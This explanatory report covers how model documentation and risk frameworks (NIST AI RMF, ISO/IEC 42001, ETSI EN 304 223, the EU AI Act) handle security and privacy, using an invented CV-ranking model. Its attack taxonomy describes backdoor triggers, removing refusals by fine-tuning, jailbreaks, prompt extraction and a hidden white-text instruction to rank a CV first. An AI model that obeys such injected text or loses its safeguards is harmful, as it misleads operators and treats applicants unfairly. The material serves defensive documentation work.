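# Security and privacy documentation for AI models: what to record about threats to models and data

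## What model documentation is, and how models and their data can be attacked

Model documentation is the written record of who built a machine-learning model, what data they used, what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The security and privacy part concerns attackers and the people whose data was used in training. It should let an outsider judge how someone could attack the model or its data, what the developer did to prevent this, how those measures were tested, and what risk remains. Developers spread this information across several kinds of document, most of which were first created for other purposes.

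### Four kinds of document

A datasheet describes a dataset by answering a set of questions about why it exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, what it suits, and who distributes and maintains it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The creator has to think the answers through, and the user relies on them to decide whether the data fit the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to trace where data came from or to prove what a dataset contains. This matters for security because a creator can answer every question honestly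 about data that someone has tampered with.

A model card describes a trained model in one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), after researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The researchers found those errors only once the systems were in use, and buyers had no document they could check for them beforehand. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the datasheet and the model card each have more than 2,000 citations, and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted the card.

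A system card describes one or more models as used in a product. Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed the format in 2022. Their paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, explains that a system for ranking posts combines many models with human review and ordinary software, so a card for any single model misses how the parts interact. Their system card opens with a diagram of the system, links to the cards for its models and walks through an example input. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration. AI laboratories now use the name for a longer report on a deployed model, its risks, its safeguards and the tests they ran. A recent example is OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

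Technical documentation here means the file that the European Union's AI Act requires a provider to keep on a system and show to authorities. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

### Security in the 2019 model card

Mitchell and her co-authors presented their proposal at a conference in January 2019, so people usually call it the 2019 model card. It has nine sections:

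1. Model details: developer, date, version, type, training method, licence, contact.
2. Intended use, including uses the developer rules out.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary.
4. Metrics, with decision thresholds and uncertainty.
5. Evaluation data.
6. Training data, in the same detail where possible.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each factor, and for combinations of factors.
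8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

None of these is about security. The closest is ethical considerations, where Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking whether the model uses sensitive data, what harms its use might cause, to whom and how likely, and what the developer did to reduce them. A developer could consider attackers when answering these questions, but nothing prompts them to. Under this heading, the sample card for a smile detector notes that the faces belong to celebrities, and the one for a toxic comment classifier notes that the model ignores a user's history to protect privacy. Neither card mentions attempts to fool the model, although people who post abusive comments have an obvious reason to try.

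Elsewhere the proposal mentions privacy techniques as an optional detail and "adversarial testing" as a separate tool to use alongside cards. Datasheets cover privacy in more detail, with questions about confidential content, consent, and whether a reader could identify individuals. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews the literature from 2019 onwards, concludes that existing standards leave out security, and proposes a section for it.

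### Who reads the record

The developer's own staff use the record to decide whether a version is fit for release, but they may not know what to look for. Appel cites an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, while 24% had not heard of any of the common attack types the interviewers mentioned.

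A company that wants to build on a model must decide whether to adopt it and which protections to add itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that model cards alone serve these companies badly, because a company's risk depends on the system around the model.

Regulators and auditors decide whether to accept the developer's claims or ask for more evidence. They have reason to ask for more because, as Mitchell and colleagues concede, a model card is only as reliable as the person who wrote it.

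The public, especially anyone the model has judged, may want to know whether there are grounds for a complaint. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. No single text will serve all four groups, and some details would also help an attacker, so Procope and colleagues envisage giving different readers different levels of information.

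### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists classify damage by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see something, integrity means that nobody has corrupted it, and availability means that it works when its users need it.

Integrity has a broader meaning in machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation as an attacker making a model fail at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants. An attacker can do this with a crafted input, without altering any files, so proving that nobody has tampered with the model does not establish its integrity in this sense.

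The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A company takes an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 200,000 past job applications so that it ranks applicants. The company keeps the fine-tuned weights on its own servers and sells employers access through an API, an interface through which their software submits applications and receives rankings. Every month it retrains the model on recruiters' feedback. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the employers are deployers.

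Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive and generative AI separately. The hiring model uses a generative model for a predictive task, so its record has to draw on both parts of their taxonomy.

### Attacks, by stage and access

What attackers can do depends on their access to the system and their knowledge of it. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and can only send queries. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. The hiring model is open to them because anyone can download and study its base model, though not the fine-tuned version. Attackers can also develop an attack on a model they have and use it against one they can't inspect, which often works. If the company wrote nothing more than "access through API only" in its record, it would understate what an outsider knows.

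In data poisoning, an attacker changes the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, either on every input or on a few chosen ones. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Attackers who control the examples but not their labels typically need more poisoned examples to plant a backdoor.

Some attackers can access a model's weights or training code. In model poisoning, an attacker alters the model directly. A developer who builds on a poisoned model may inherit the damage, and a backdoor can survive further fine-tuning. Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its refusals and other safety behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention.

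After release, an attacker may control only something the model reads. Evasion means altering an input, often in ways a person would not notice, so that the model gets it wrong. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

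The remaining attacks need nothing beyond the ability to send queries:

- Direct prompting comes from the model's own user, who words a request so as to override its instructions or restrictions. A jailbreak is the variety that aims at forbidden output, and prompt extraction the variety that aims at the operator's hidden instructions.
- Energy-latency attacks consist of inputs that demand unusual amounts of computation. They slow the service down for everyone else.
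- Data extraction recovers training data from a model. It exploits memorisation, the storage of particular training examples in the weights. The taxonomy lists data reconstruction separately, for attacks that work back to individual records from aggregate information or from a predictive model.
- Membership inference establishes whether a given record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, for instance if the data came from patients with a rare disease.
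- Attribute inference fills in a sensitive detail about someone whose record the attacker partly knows. Property inference estimates a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of records with some trait.
- Model extraction copies a model's parameters or behaviour. It is often a step towards something else, since an attacker with a good copy can prepare white-box attacks on it.

Each of these could reach the hiring model. The table gives one route apiece.

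| Attack | What it damages | A route into the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Integrity, availability | Someone hijacks a recruiter's account and marks good applicants as unsuitable before the monthly retraining |
| Backdoor through poisoned data | Integrity | A group submits strong applications that share an odd phrase, waits for the retraining, then puts the phrase in a weak one |
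| Model poisoning | Integrity, availability | The company downloads a tampered copy of the base model |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Limits on use | An insider retrains the model so that it no longer refuses to guess at applicants' health |
| Evasion | Integrity | An applicant pads a CV with terms that lift its score but would not impress a recruiter |
| Indirect prompt injection | Integrity, availability, confidentiality | An applicant hides a line of white text telling the model to rank this CV first |
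| Direct prompting | Limits on use, confidentiality | A recruiter words a request so that the model reveals its hidden ranking instructions |
| Energy-latency attack | Availability | A customer submits files built to make each ranking as slow as possible |
| Data extraction or reconstruction | Confidentiality | Someone gets the model to continue the first line of a CV, and it supplies a past applicant's phone number |
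| Membership inference | Confidentiality | An employer tests whether a current employee's CV was in the training data, and so learns that the employee has been job-hunting |
| Attribute or property inference | Confidentiality | A rival estimates what share of past applicants disclosed a disability |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality | A competitor sends in thousands of CVs and trains a copy on the rankings |

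Poisoning is a recurring danger for this company because it retrains monthly. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attackers counted on the operators to keep updating their models with new input.

The taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform underneath a model to ordinary cybersecurity. A record that followed the taxonomy alone would therefore omit the theft of weights from a company's server, even though this gives the thief a more complete copy of the model than any competitor could get through an API account.

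### Attack, misuse and failure

Suppose the hiring model begins to rank older applicants low. Someone may have poisoned the feedback, which would be an attack. Or recruiters may have always favoured younger people, and the model learned the habit from them. That would be an ordinary failure rather than an attack, and the evidence would belong with the card's performance results. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws, including inaccuracy, from their subject. The rankings alone may not show which of the two happened, which is one reason to record where feedback came from.

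Misuse differs from an attack on the model because a person uses a working model to harm somebody else. For example, a fraudster might use the hiring company's model to write fake job offers that collect bank details. Jailbreaks combine the two, because the user attacks the model's restrictions in order to misuse it. Vassilev and colleagues handle this overlap by adding a fourth attacker goal for generative AI, "misuse enablement", which covers defeating technical restrictions, whatever harm the attacker intends. A similar division seems workable for documentation, with the security record covering how well the restrictions hold and the developer separately assessing the harms they are meant to prevent. Misuse of a model without any restrictions would then not count as an attack.

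### Where security and privacy part

Security and privacy overlap when an attacker extracts personal data from a model. Data extraction from the hiring model would breach both the company's security and the applicants' privacy. A competitor who copies the model takes a trade secret, but does not necessarily learn anything about an applicant. Researchers in this field blur this distinction by using "privacy" for any leak, including a leak of a model's own architecture or weights. Vassilev and colleagues follow that usage, but note that "confidentiality" is the more common word in traditional cybersecurity.

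Protections can be divided in the same way. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a trained model. It protects the people in the training data but does not guarantee that the model can't be copied. Encryption during training hides the data while the model is being trained, but the finished model may still reveal that data in its answers to queries. A documentation entry that reads "privacy protected" is nearly useless unless it specifies what the measure protects and against whom.

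People's privacy can also be violated without an attack. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the people in a dataset knew their data was being collected, agreed to it, and can withdraw their consent. The hiring company could block every attack in the table and still have trained its model on 200,000 applications from people who didn't know their applications would be used that way.

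## How risk management frameworks ask for security and privacy risks to be assessed, managed and reported

A risk management framework is a published set of practices for finding an organisation's risks, judging how serious they are, deciding what to do about them and checking the results. The 2019 model card has no section on attackers, so these frameworks are an obvious place for a developer to look for one. People who judge a record also need to know the frameworks, because a developer who claims to follow one may have committed to less than the claim suggests.

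NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size and sector. It has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, map covers the system's setting and what could go wrong, measure covers testing, and manage covers decisions and follow-up. Each function is divided into numbered subcategories, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) words as finished states, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", leaving the method to the organisation. NIST adds that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select the subcategories they want. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's statement that it follows the framework unless the developer lists the subcategories it selected.

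Leakage of training data, one threat to the hiring model, illustrates how the functions connect. Suppose the company worries that an employer could get the model to produce a past applicant's phone number.

### Govern: who answers for a leak

Before anyone tests for leaks, the company decides who is responsible for them. Under GOVERN 2.1 it documents roles and lines of communication, and under GOVERN 2.3 its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. A useful entry for the hiring model would name who can halt a monthly retraining and who responds when an applicant reports that the model revealed their address. GOVERN 1.1 covers legal requirements, which for 200,000 job applications will usually include data protection law.

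GOVERN 1.7, which covers retiring systems safely, is easy to overlook. The company produces a new version of the model every month, and each old version may still contain memorised applications. If the company protects the current weights but leaves the previous twelve versions on a shared drive, those applications could still be exposed.

### Map: what could leak, and to whom

The company next describes the threat. MAP 1.1 covers the system's uses, users and setting, and MAP 4.1 and 4.2 cover the risks and controls for third-party components. MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of each impact, which the company can estimate from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback.

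For the hiring model, the company would write that the applications contain names, phone numbers, work histories and sometimes a disclosed disability, that employers can submit any text through the API, and that recruiters' feedback may add new personal data every month. It would also have to disclose that it has never seen the data another party used to train the base model. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion document usually called the Generative AI Profile, lists this lack of visibility as one reason the risks of generative models are hard to estimate.

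The later testing depends on this description, because NIST limits both subcategories on security and privacy testing to risks "as identified in the map function". If nobody at the company thinks of leakage during mapping, the company can complete both subcategories without testing for it. It helps if a reviewer reads the list of threats before the test results and asks what is missing from it.

MAP 1.5 covers risk tolerance, meaning how much risk the organisation will accept. NIST does not set a level. The company could write that it will not release a version that gives out any past applicant's contact details during an agreed set of 10,000 test queries. The 10,000 figure is only an example, and another company might choose differently, but a reader can compare this limit with a test result. If the company wrote only "we have a low tolerance for privacy incidents", nobody could show that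 it had breached that statement.

### Measure: what the company tests and what it can't

The two most relevant subcategories are MEASURE 2.7, which calls for an AI system's "security and resilience" to be "evaluated and documented", and MEASURE 2.10, which calls for "privacy risk" to be "examined and documented". A resilient system keeps working, or fails in a controlled way, when something unexpected happens. A leak from the hiring model belongs under both subcategories. It is a security concern as well as a privacy risk because elsewhere in the framework NIST lists the theft of training data through a system's own interface among common security concerns.

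The duplication is useful because the security entry covers how an attacker could get the data out and how well the defences held, while the privacy entry covers whose data it was and how exposure would affect them. For example, a test might recover only five of 200,000 applications, which looks like a good security result. If all five disclosed a disability, the privacy entry should record that.

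Neither subcategory specifies a test. The Generative AI Profile is more concrete. NIST released the final text on 26 July 2024, with 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. The public draft from that April had 13 risks and more than 400 actions, so action numbers copied from the draft may not match. For MEASURE 2.7, the final actions include:

- assessing the likelihood and size of threats such as backdoors, data breaches and theft of weights;
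- red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, against prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction;
- verifying that fine-tuning has not weakened the safety and security controls;
- measuring how many of the recommendations from security checks and incidents the organisation has carried out.

The suggested actions for MEASURE 2.10 include red-teaming the model to find out whether it outputs samples of its training data or reveals personal information, and verifying that developers have removed duplicates from the training data. The check for duplicates suits the hiring model because someone who applied for forty jobs may have sent the same CV forty times, and models tend to memorise text that is repeated in their training data.

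The profile has gaps because its suggested actions mostly address the four subjects that NIST's working group concentrated on: governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure. Several of the actions under MEASURE 2.7 are about proving that content came from an AI system, which has little to do with protecting job applications. NIST publishes its guidance on differential privacy separately.

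Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation must document the risks that it "will not – or cannot" measure. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, adds that the organisation should justify each omission and record the metrics it considered but did not use.

Risks that a company "will not" measure and risks that it "cannot" measure deserve separate entries. The hiring company cannot fully test for leakage of the base model's original training data, because it doesn't have that data to compare with the outputs. It might also decide not to test for membership inference because the work would cost too much. An employer who read this in the record could, for example, pay for the membership inference test or ask for a lower price. If the record listed only the tests that the company ran, the employer would probably assume that it had tested for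 everything.

NIST's MEASURE 1.3 also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The Playbook recommends checking that these people have enough independence, standing and resources to do the job. This may be the hardest part for a small company to satisfy honestly, since the only engineer who understands the model may have trained it.

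### Manage: what the company does about the risk that remains

MANAGE 1.1 is the decision whether to go ahead with the system at all. If the company proceeds, it ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and plans a response to the most serious. NIST lists four options in MANAGE 1.3:

- Mitigating: the company strips contact details from applications before training, or restricts the API to returning a score.
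- Transferring: it buys insurance, or makes employers liable by contract for misuse.
- Avoiding: it stops training on the free-text parts of applications.
- Accepting: it writes down that it will live with the risk.

Transferring a risk through insurance can cover the company's costs after a leak, but an applicant's phone number remains just as exposed.

In MANAGE 1.4, NIST asks organisations to document the residual risk for "downstream acquirers" and "end users", and defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Few organisations could calculate that sum, since a 2% chance of leaking a phone number and an unknown chance of a backdoor have no common unit. It is more realistic to list each remaining risk with the evidence for its size and the name of whoever accepted it.

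A more serious problem is that MANAGE 1.4 names only acquirers and end users. In the hiring example, these are employers and recruiters, but the leaked data belongs to past applicants. A company could therefore satisfy the wording by describing the risk to its customers alone. Other subcategories do cover the applicants, including MAP 5.1 on impacts and MANAGE 4.3, under which organisations communicate incidents to "affected communities". But applicants who first learn of the risk from an incident notice learn too late, so the company would do better to include them in the residual risk entry from the start.

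The remaining subcategories apply after release. MANAGE 2.4 asks organizations to assign responsibility for switching off a system that does not work as intended, and MANAGE 3.2 asks them to keep monitoring the pre-trained models they build on. For example, if researchers discover in March that the base model leaks data, the hiring company should have a way to find out before the April retraining.

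### How far NIST's newer documents have got

Much of NIST's other work on AI security was unfinished in early December 2026, so a record that cites any of it should give the version and date.

NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 is still the one to cite. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The subcategories on security and privacy mention none of these, and GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, seems much more likely to change. But the revision could change the numbering, and a reference to "MEASURE 2.7" without a version number might then point to a different subcategory. The main web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* also announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical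 infrastructure.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so recent NIST pages refer to "SI". NIST uses the new term for ordinary AI systems, including the hiring model. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attackers who use AI. Only the first directly concerns a model's own documentation. NIST published this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST had planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026, but in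 mid-November the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The draft profile used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever AI raised no special issue, and commenters found this ambiguous. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, NIST prefers to state that it identified no considerations specific to AI, and argues that a set phrase is clearer than an empty cell. A similar statement is worth using in model documentation, because a blank next to "encryption of weights" could mean that ordinary encryption is enough or that nobody checked.

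The control overlays are further behind. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are safeguards such as access limits and logging. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance made by tailoring a standard baseline. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five planned use cases: adapting generative models, fine-tuning predictive models, single agents, multiple agents, and controls for developers. The hiring model would need at least three of these, because the company is a developer that has adapted a generative model to make predictions.

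The latest text on that page, from January 2026, is an annotated outline of the predictive overlay. NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has already put in place NIST's moderate baseline, the standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm. A start-up that adopted only the overlay would have the AI-specific protections but might lack the ordinary ones.

NIST is also replacing its taxonomy of attacks. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of the next edition (NIST, 2026), which focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still the latest final version.

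### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company can pay an accredited body to audit it and certify that it meets the standard, whereas NIST's framework has no certification.

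The company must assess its AI risks, choose how to treat them, and separately assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 reference controls, including ones on technical documentation, event logs and data provenance. The company compares its own measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each control. Management must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

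If the company selling the hiring model applied for a certificate, an auditor would look for a risk assessment that covers leakage, a treatment plan, a manager's approval and evidence of internal audits. The auditor would not normally query the model to check whether it reveals phone numbers. A certificate applies only to the scope written on it. A company can obtain one for its customer-service chatbot and display the logo on the page that sells its hiring model, so an employer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability.

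Two related standards address attacks and privacy more directly. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27091 on protecting privacy in them. ISO circulated both as drafts in 2025, so a record that cites either should state which draft or published version the company used. Because both only give guidance, a company can't be certified against them as it can against ISO/IEC 42001.

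### The UK code and the ETSI baseline

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then developed the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. This standard is separate from the harmonised standards that support the EU AI Act. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

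Principle 8, on documenting data, models and prompts, is the closest thing in any of these frameworks to a specification for a security record. Its main provisions are:

- Developers shall keep a clear audit trail of the system's design and their plans for maintaining it after release.
- That documentation should include the sources of training data (with fine-tuning and feedback data), the intended scope and limits, guardrails, retention times, how often to review the system, and ways it might fail.
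- Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for any model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
- Developers who train on public data shall document where it came from and how they obtained it, and should record the address and the time of collection.
- Developers should log changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the model works.

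Developers often discover poisoning after training, if at all. When someone reports that a web page carried poisoned text during a particular week, a developer who recorded page addresses and collection times can check whether they collected the page that week.

The hiring company could act on most of this list within days. It could check the base model's hash against the one the developer published, record which recruiter supplied each piece of feedback, and log every edit to its hidden ranking instructions. The log may matter most, because changing one sentence in those instructions could reorder applicants as much as a month of retraining, without changing the model's weights.

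Other principles in the standard cover leakage. Developers and operators shall analyse threats to their systems, and the standard lists membership inference among the threats to consider. Developers should check whether a model's outputs would let someone reconstruct non-public training data. A developer that cannot resolve a threat shall tell the operators, so that they can plan for it. This resembles NIST's treatment of residual risk but is easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether the developer sent the message.

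### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What the organisation must assess | What it must write down | Who checks | Any threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, with the Generative AI Profile (voluntary) | Risks that it identified in mapping, including security, resilience and privacy | Risk tolerance, test methods and results, unmeasured risks, responses, residual risk | Nobody by default; NIST recommends independent assessors | None; the organisation sets its own tolerance |
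| NIST Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft, voluntary) | Cybersecurity outcomes for AI systems, AI-enabled defence and AI-enabled attacks | No fixed document; the organisation uses the profile to plan and justify its work | Nobody by default | None; the draft has three priority levels, which NIST proposes to drop |
| NIST control overlays (outline only) | Which SP 800-53 controls the system needs | How it has applied each control | Assessors, in federal agencies; elsewhere, whoever a contract names | The outline assumes the moderate baseline; no test scores |
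| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI risks, and impacts on individuals and society | Risk assessment, treatment plan, statement of applicability, audit results | Internal auditors, and a certification body if the company wants a certificate | Requirements for the management system; none for the model's behaviour |
| ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091 (guidance, in draft in 2025) | Security threats and privacy risks specific to AI | Recommendations only | Nobody by default | None |
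| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code (voluntary) | Threats, including poisoning and membership inference; security tests before release | Audit trail, data sources, hashes, changes to prompts, unresolved threats | The organisation itself, or a customer who makes it a contract term | Yes-or-no requirements; no test scores |

### Can a company satisfy a process without making its model safer?

None of these frameworks sets a numerical limit on how much a model may leak. Critics can object that a company could therefore follow them and still release a model that leaks personal data. Suppose the hiring company finds in testing that one query in fifty produces a past applicant's phone number. If it documents the result, has a manager accept the risk, and releases the model, it has done what MEASURE 2.10 and MANAGE 1.4 describe. It could probably also keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, provided that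 its own criteria for acceptable risk allowed the decision.

Under MEASURE 2.6 of NIST's framework, the organisation demonstrates that a system is safe and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". MEASURE 2.7, on security, and MEASURE 2.10, on privacy, contain no such condition. A developer can still apply its risk tolerance to all three, and a reviewer can reasonably ask why if it hasn't.

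Without a duty to test and record, the company might never have known about the leak. The record can also be used against the company. An employer who reads "one query in fifty" can refuse to buy, and a regulator can ask who accepted that figure and why. This requires somebody outside the company to see the record, which most of the frameworks in the table do not guarantee.

NIST's discussion of the Cyber AI Profile gives the fullest reasoning for not setting a limit, although it concerns priority levels rather than pass marks. The draft profile marked each cybersecurity outcome as high, moderate or foundational priority. After analysing more than 1,400 comments, NIST now prefers to remove the levels because priorities differ between healthcare, retail and critical infrastructure, and because today's urgent measure may soon be normal business practice, which would date the document. NIST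 also worries that a company might fail to get funding for something essential because the profile had labelled it a low priority.

Test scores would become outdated even faster. A leakage limit depends on the attack that the testers used, so a model that passes against one year's methods may fail against the next year's without having changed. A single limit would also suit few cases, because a simple leakage rate counts a leaked phone number the same as a leaked HIV diagnosis. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating as the approach to AI security. This is a good reason to distrust a permanent pass mark, but a much weaker reason to release the current version of a model without any pass mark.

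The case against numbers is also compatible with requiring minimum practices. Some commenters on the profile suggested agreeing minimum standards for practices such as telemetry (automatic records of what a system does), provenance checks and tests of recovery after a failure. Such requirements are slow to go out of date. The ETSI rule on hashes, for example, will make sense for as long as people share model files, even if new attacks are invented. However, following these rules doesn't establish whether the hiring model leaks.

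The most workable approach seems to be for the developer to set its own limit in writing before it runs the test. NIST's framework already covers the tolerance (MAP 1.5), the result (MEASURE 2.10) and the decision (MANAGE 1.1). The Playbook recommends defining acceptable limits for a system's performance and what to do when it goes beyond them. The date the limit was set matters as much as the figure, because a company that chooses its limit after seeing the results will tend to choose one that those results already meet.

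A developer could still pick a generous limit, and only outside pressure is likely to prevent that. Such pressure exists in some sectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). It covers testing, documentation, independent challenge and outside vendors, and includes illustrative risk tiers. If a bank bought the hiring service, an examiner could ask for the vendor's test results, and the bank would then have to request them from the vendor.

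The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care. If so, the profile's voluntary status will do little to protect a company that ignored it, and an entry reading "not measured, because of cost" could be used as evidence in court. Some lawyers will conclude that their clients should write less down, so developers may not keep honest records unless a law or a customer requires them.

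## What the law requires in writing

Laws in the European Union, two US states and China require some AI developers to record how they secured a model or what data they trained it on. Most of these duties fall on the largest developers or on services open to the public. But under the EU's AI Act, even a small company must keep a full technical file if it sells a system that helps decide who gets a job.

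### The attacks listed in Article 15

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. AI in products covered by those laws can also be high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment. The hiring model ranks job applicants, so it falls under Annex III.

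Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists what the provider's technical solutions must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulating pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model err (evasion, in NIST's vocabulary);
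- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks, so a record that describes only prevention is incomplete. For example, if the hiring company filters recruiters' feedback to keep poisoned entries out, it would also have to explain how it would notice a bad batch that got through and return to the previous month's version.

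"Confidentiality attacks" and "model flaws" are vague. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines a confidentiality attack broadly enough to include membership inference, model extraction and the theft of hidden instructions. "Model flaws" looks out of place, because a flaw is not an attack. In AESIA (2025), a guide to Article 15 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, the term refers to outsiders exploiting faults in the system. On this reading, the record should cover a fault that lets one employer see another's applicants, while ordinary inaccuracy belongs under the Act's separate accuracy requirement.

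The list does not include prompt injection. The general duty seems to cover it, because an applicant who hides instructions in a CV is an outsider trying to alter the system's output. The draft standard also has a separate subclause on threats to generative models. But a provider that covered only the five named items would leave out one of the easiest attacks for an applicant to carry out.

It is also unclear whether a customer can be an "unauthorised third party". Recruiters have permission to use the hiring model, but one might try to extract past applicants' details. AESIA includes legitimate users who misuse a system and insiders with access they should not have, though a court could read the phrase more narrowly. Leaving recruiters out of the record would still be unwise, because they can send the model as many queries as their contract allows.

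### What goes in the technical file

A provider must draw up technical documentation before it places a high-risk system on the market. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which has nine numbered points. These are the entries that bear most directly on security:

| Entry | What the provider must describe | What the hiring company could write |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | How it developed the system, including any pre-trained systems from third parties | The base model's name, version and source, and how fine-tuning changed it |
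| 2(d) | Training data: provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning | Who supplied the 200,000 applications, who labelled them, and how feedback enters each month |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant | The monthly retraining, and the checks a new version must pass |
| 2(g) | Tests, test data, metrics and logs, with reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons" | Each poisoning or leakage test, its result, and the engineer who signed for it |
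| 2(h) | "Cybersecurity measures put in place" | Annex IV gives no further detail |
| 5 | The risk management system under Article 9 | How the company found each risk, what it did, and what risk remains |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied or, where there are none, the solutions adopted instead | Why its chosen measures satisfy Article 15 |

The signature required by 2(g) shows anyone judging a file who can answer questions about the test, and the date shows whether the company ran it before release or after a complaint. The entry also covers the planned changes under 2(f). If the hiring company tested its January version thoroughly and nothing since, by June it would have released five versions without a signed report.

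Entry 2(d) is mainly about data quality, but it is also the entry in the Annex that helps most against poisoning, provided the company records which recruiter supplied each rating. Describing the provenance only as "feedback from customers" would be accurate but would not help an investigator.

### Five words on cybersecurity

Entry 2(h) reads in full: "cybersecurity measures put in place". It does not mention attackers, test results or measures the provider rejected. A company could write "firewall, encryption, access controls" and claim to have completed the entry, although none of these would stop an applicant's hidden text from reaching the model.

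The rest of the Act makes such a short answer hard to defend. Under Article 11, the documentation must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities enough information to assess this. Article 15(5) is one of those requirements, so the measures in 2(h) must address the attacks listed there. Entry 2(g) also covers the metrics a provider used to measure robustness and compliance with "other relevant requirements", so the rule on signed reports seems to apply to security tests. A reviewer can therefore treat 2(g), 2(h) and 5 as a single entry, and ask which risk each measure addresses and which test showed that it worked.

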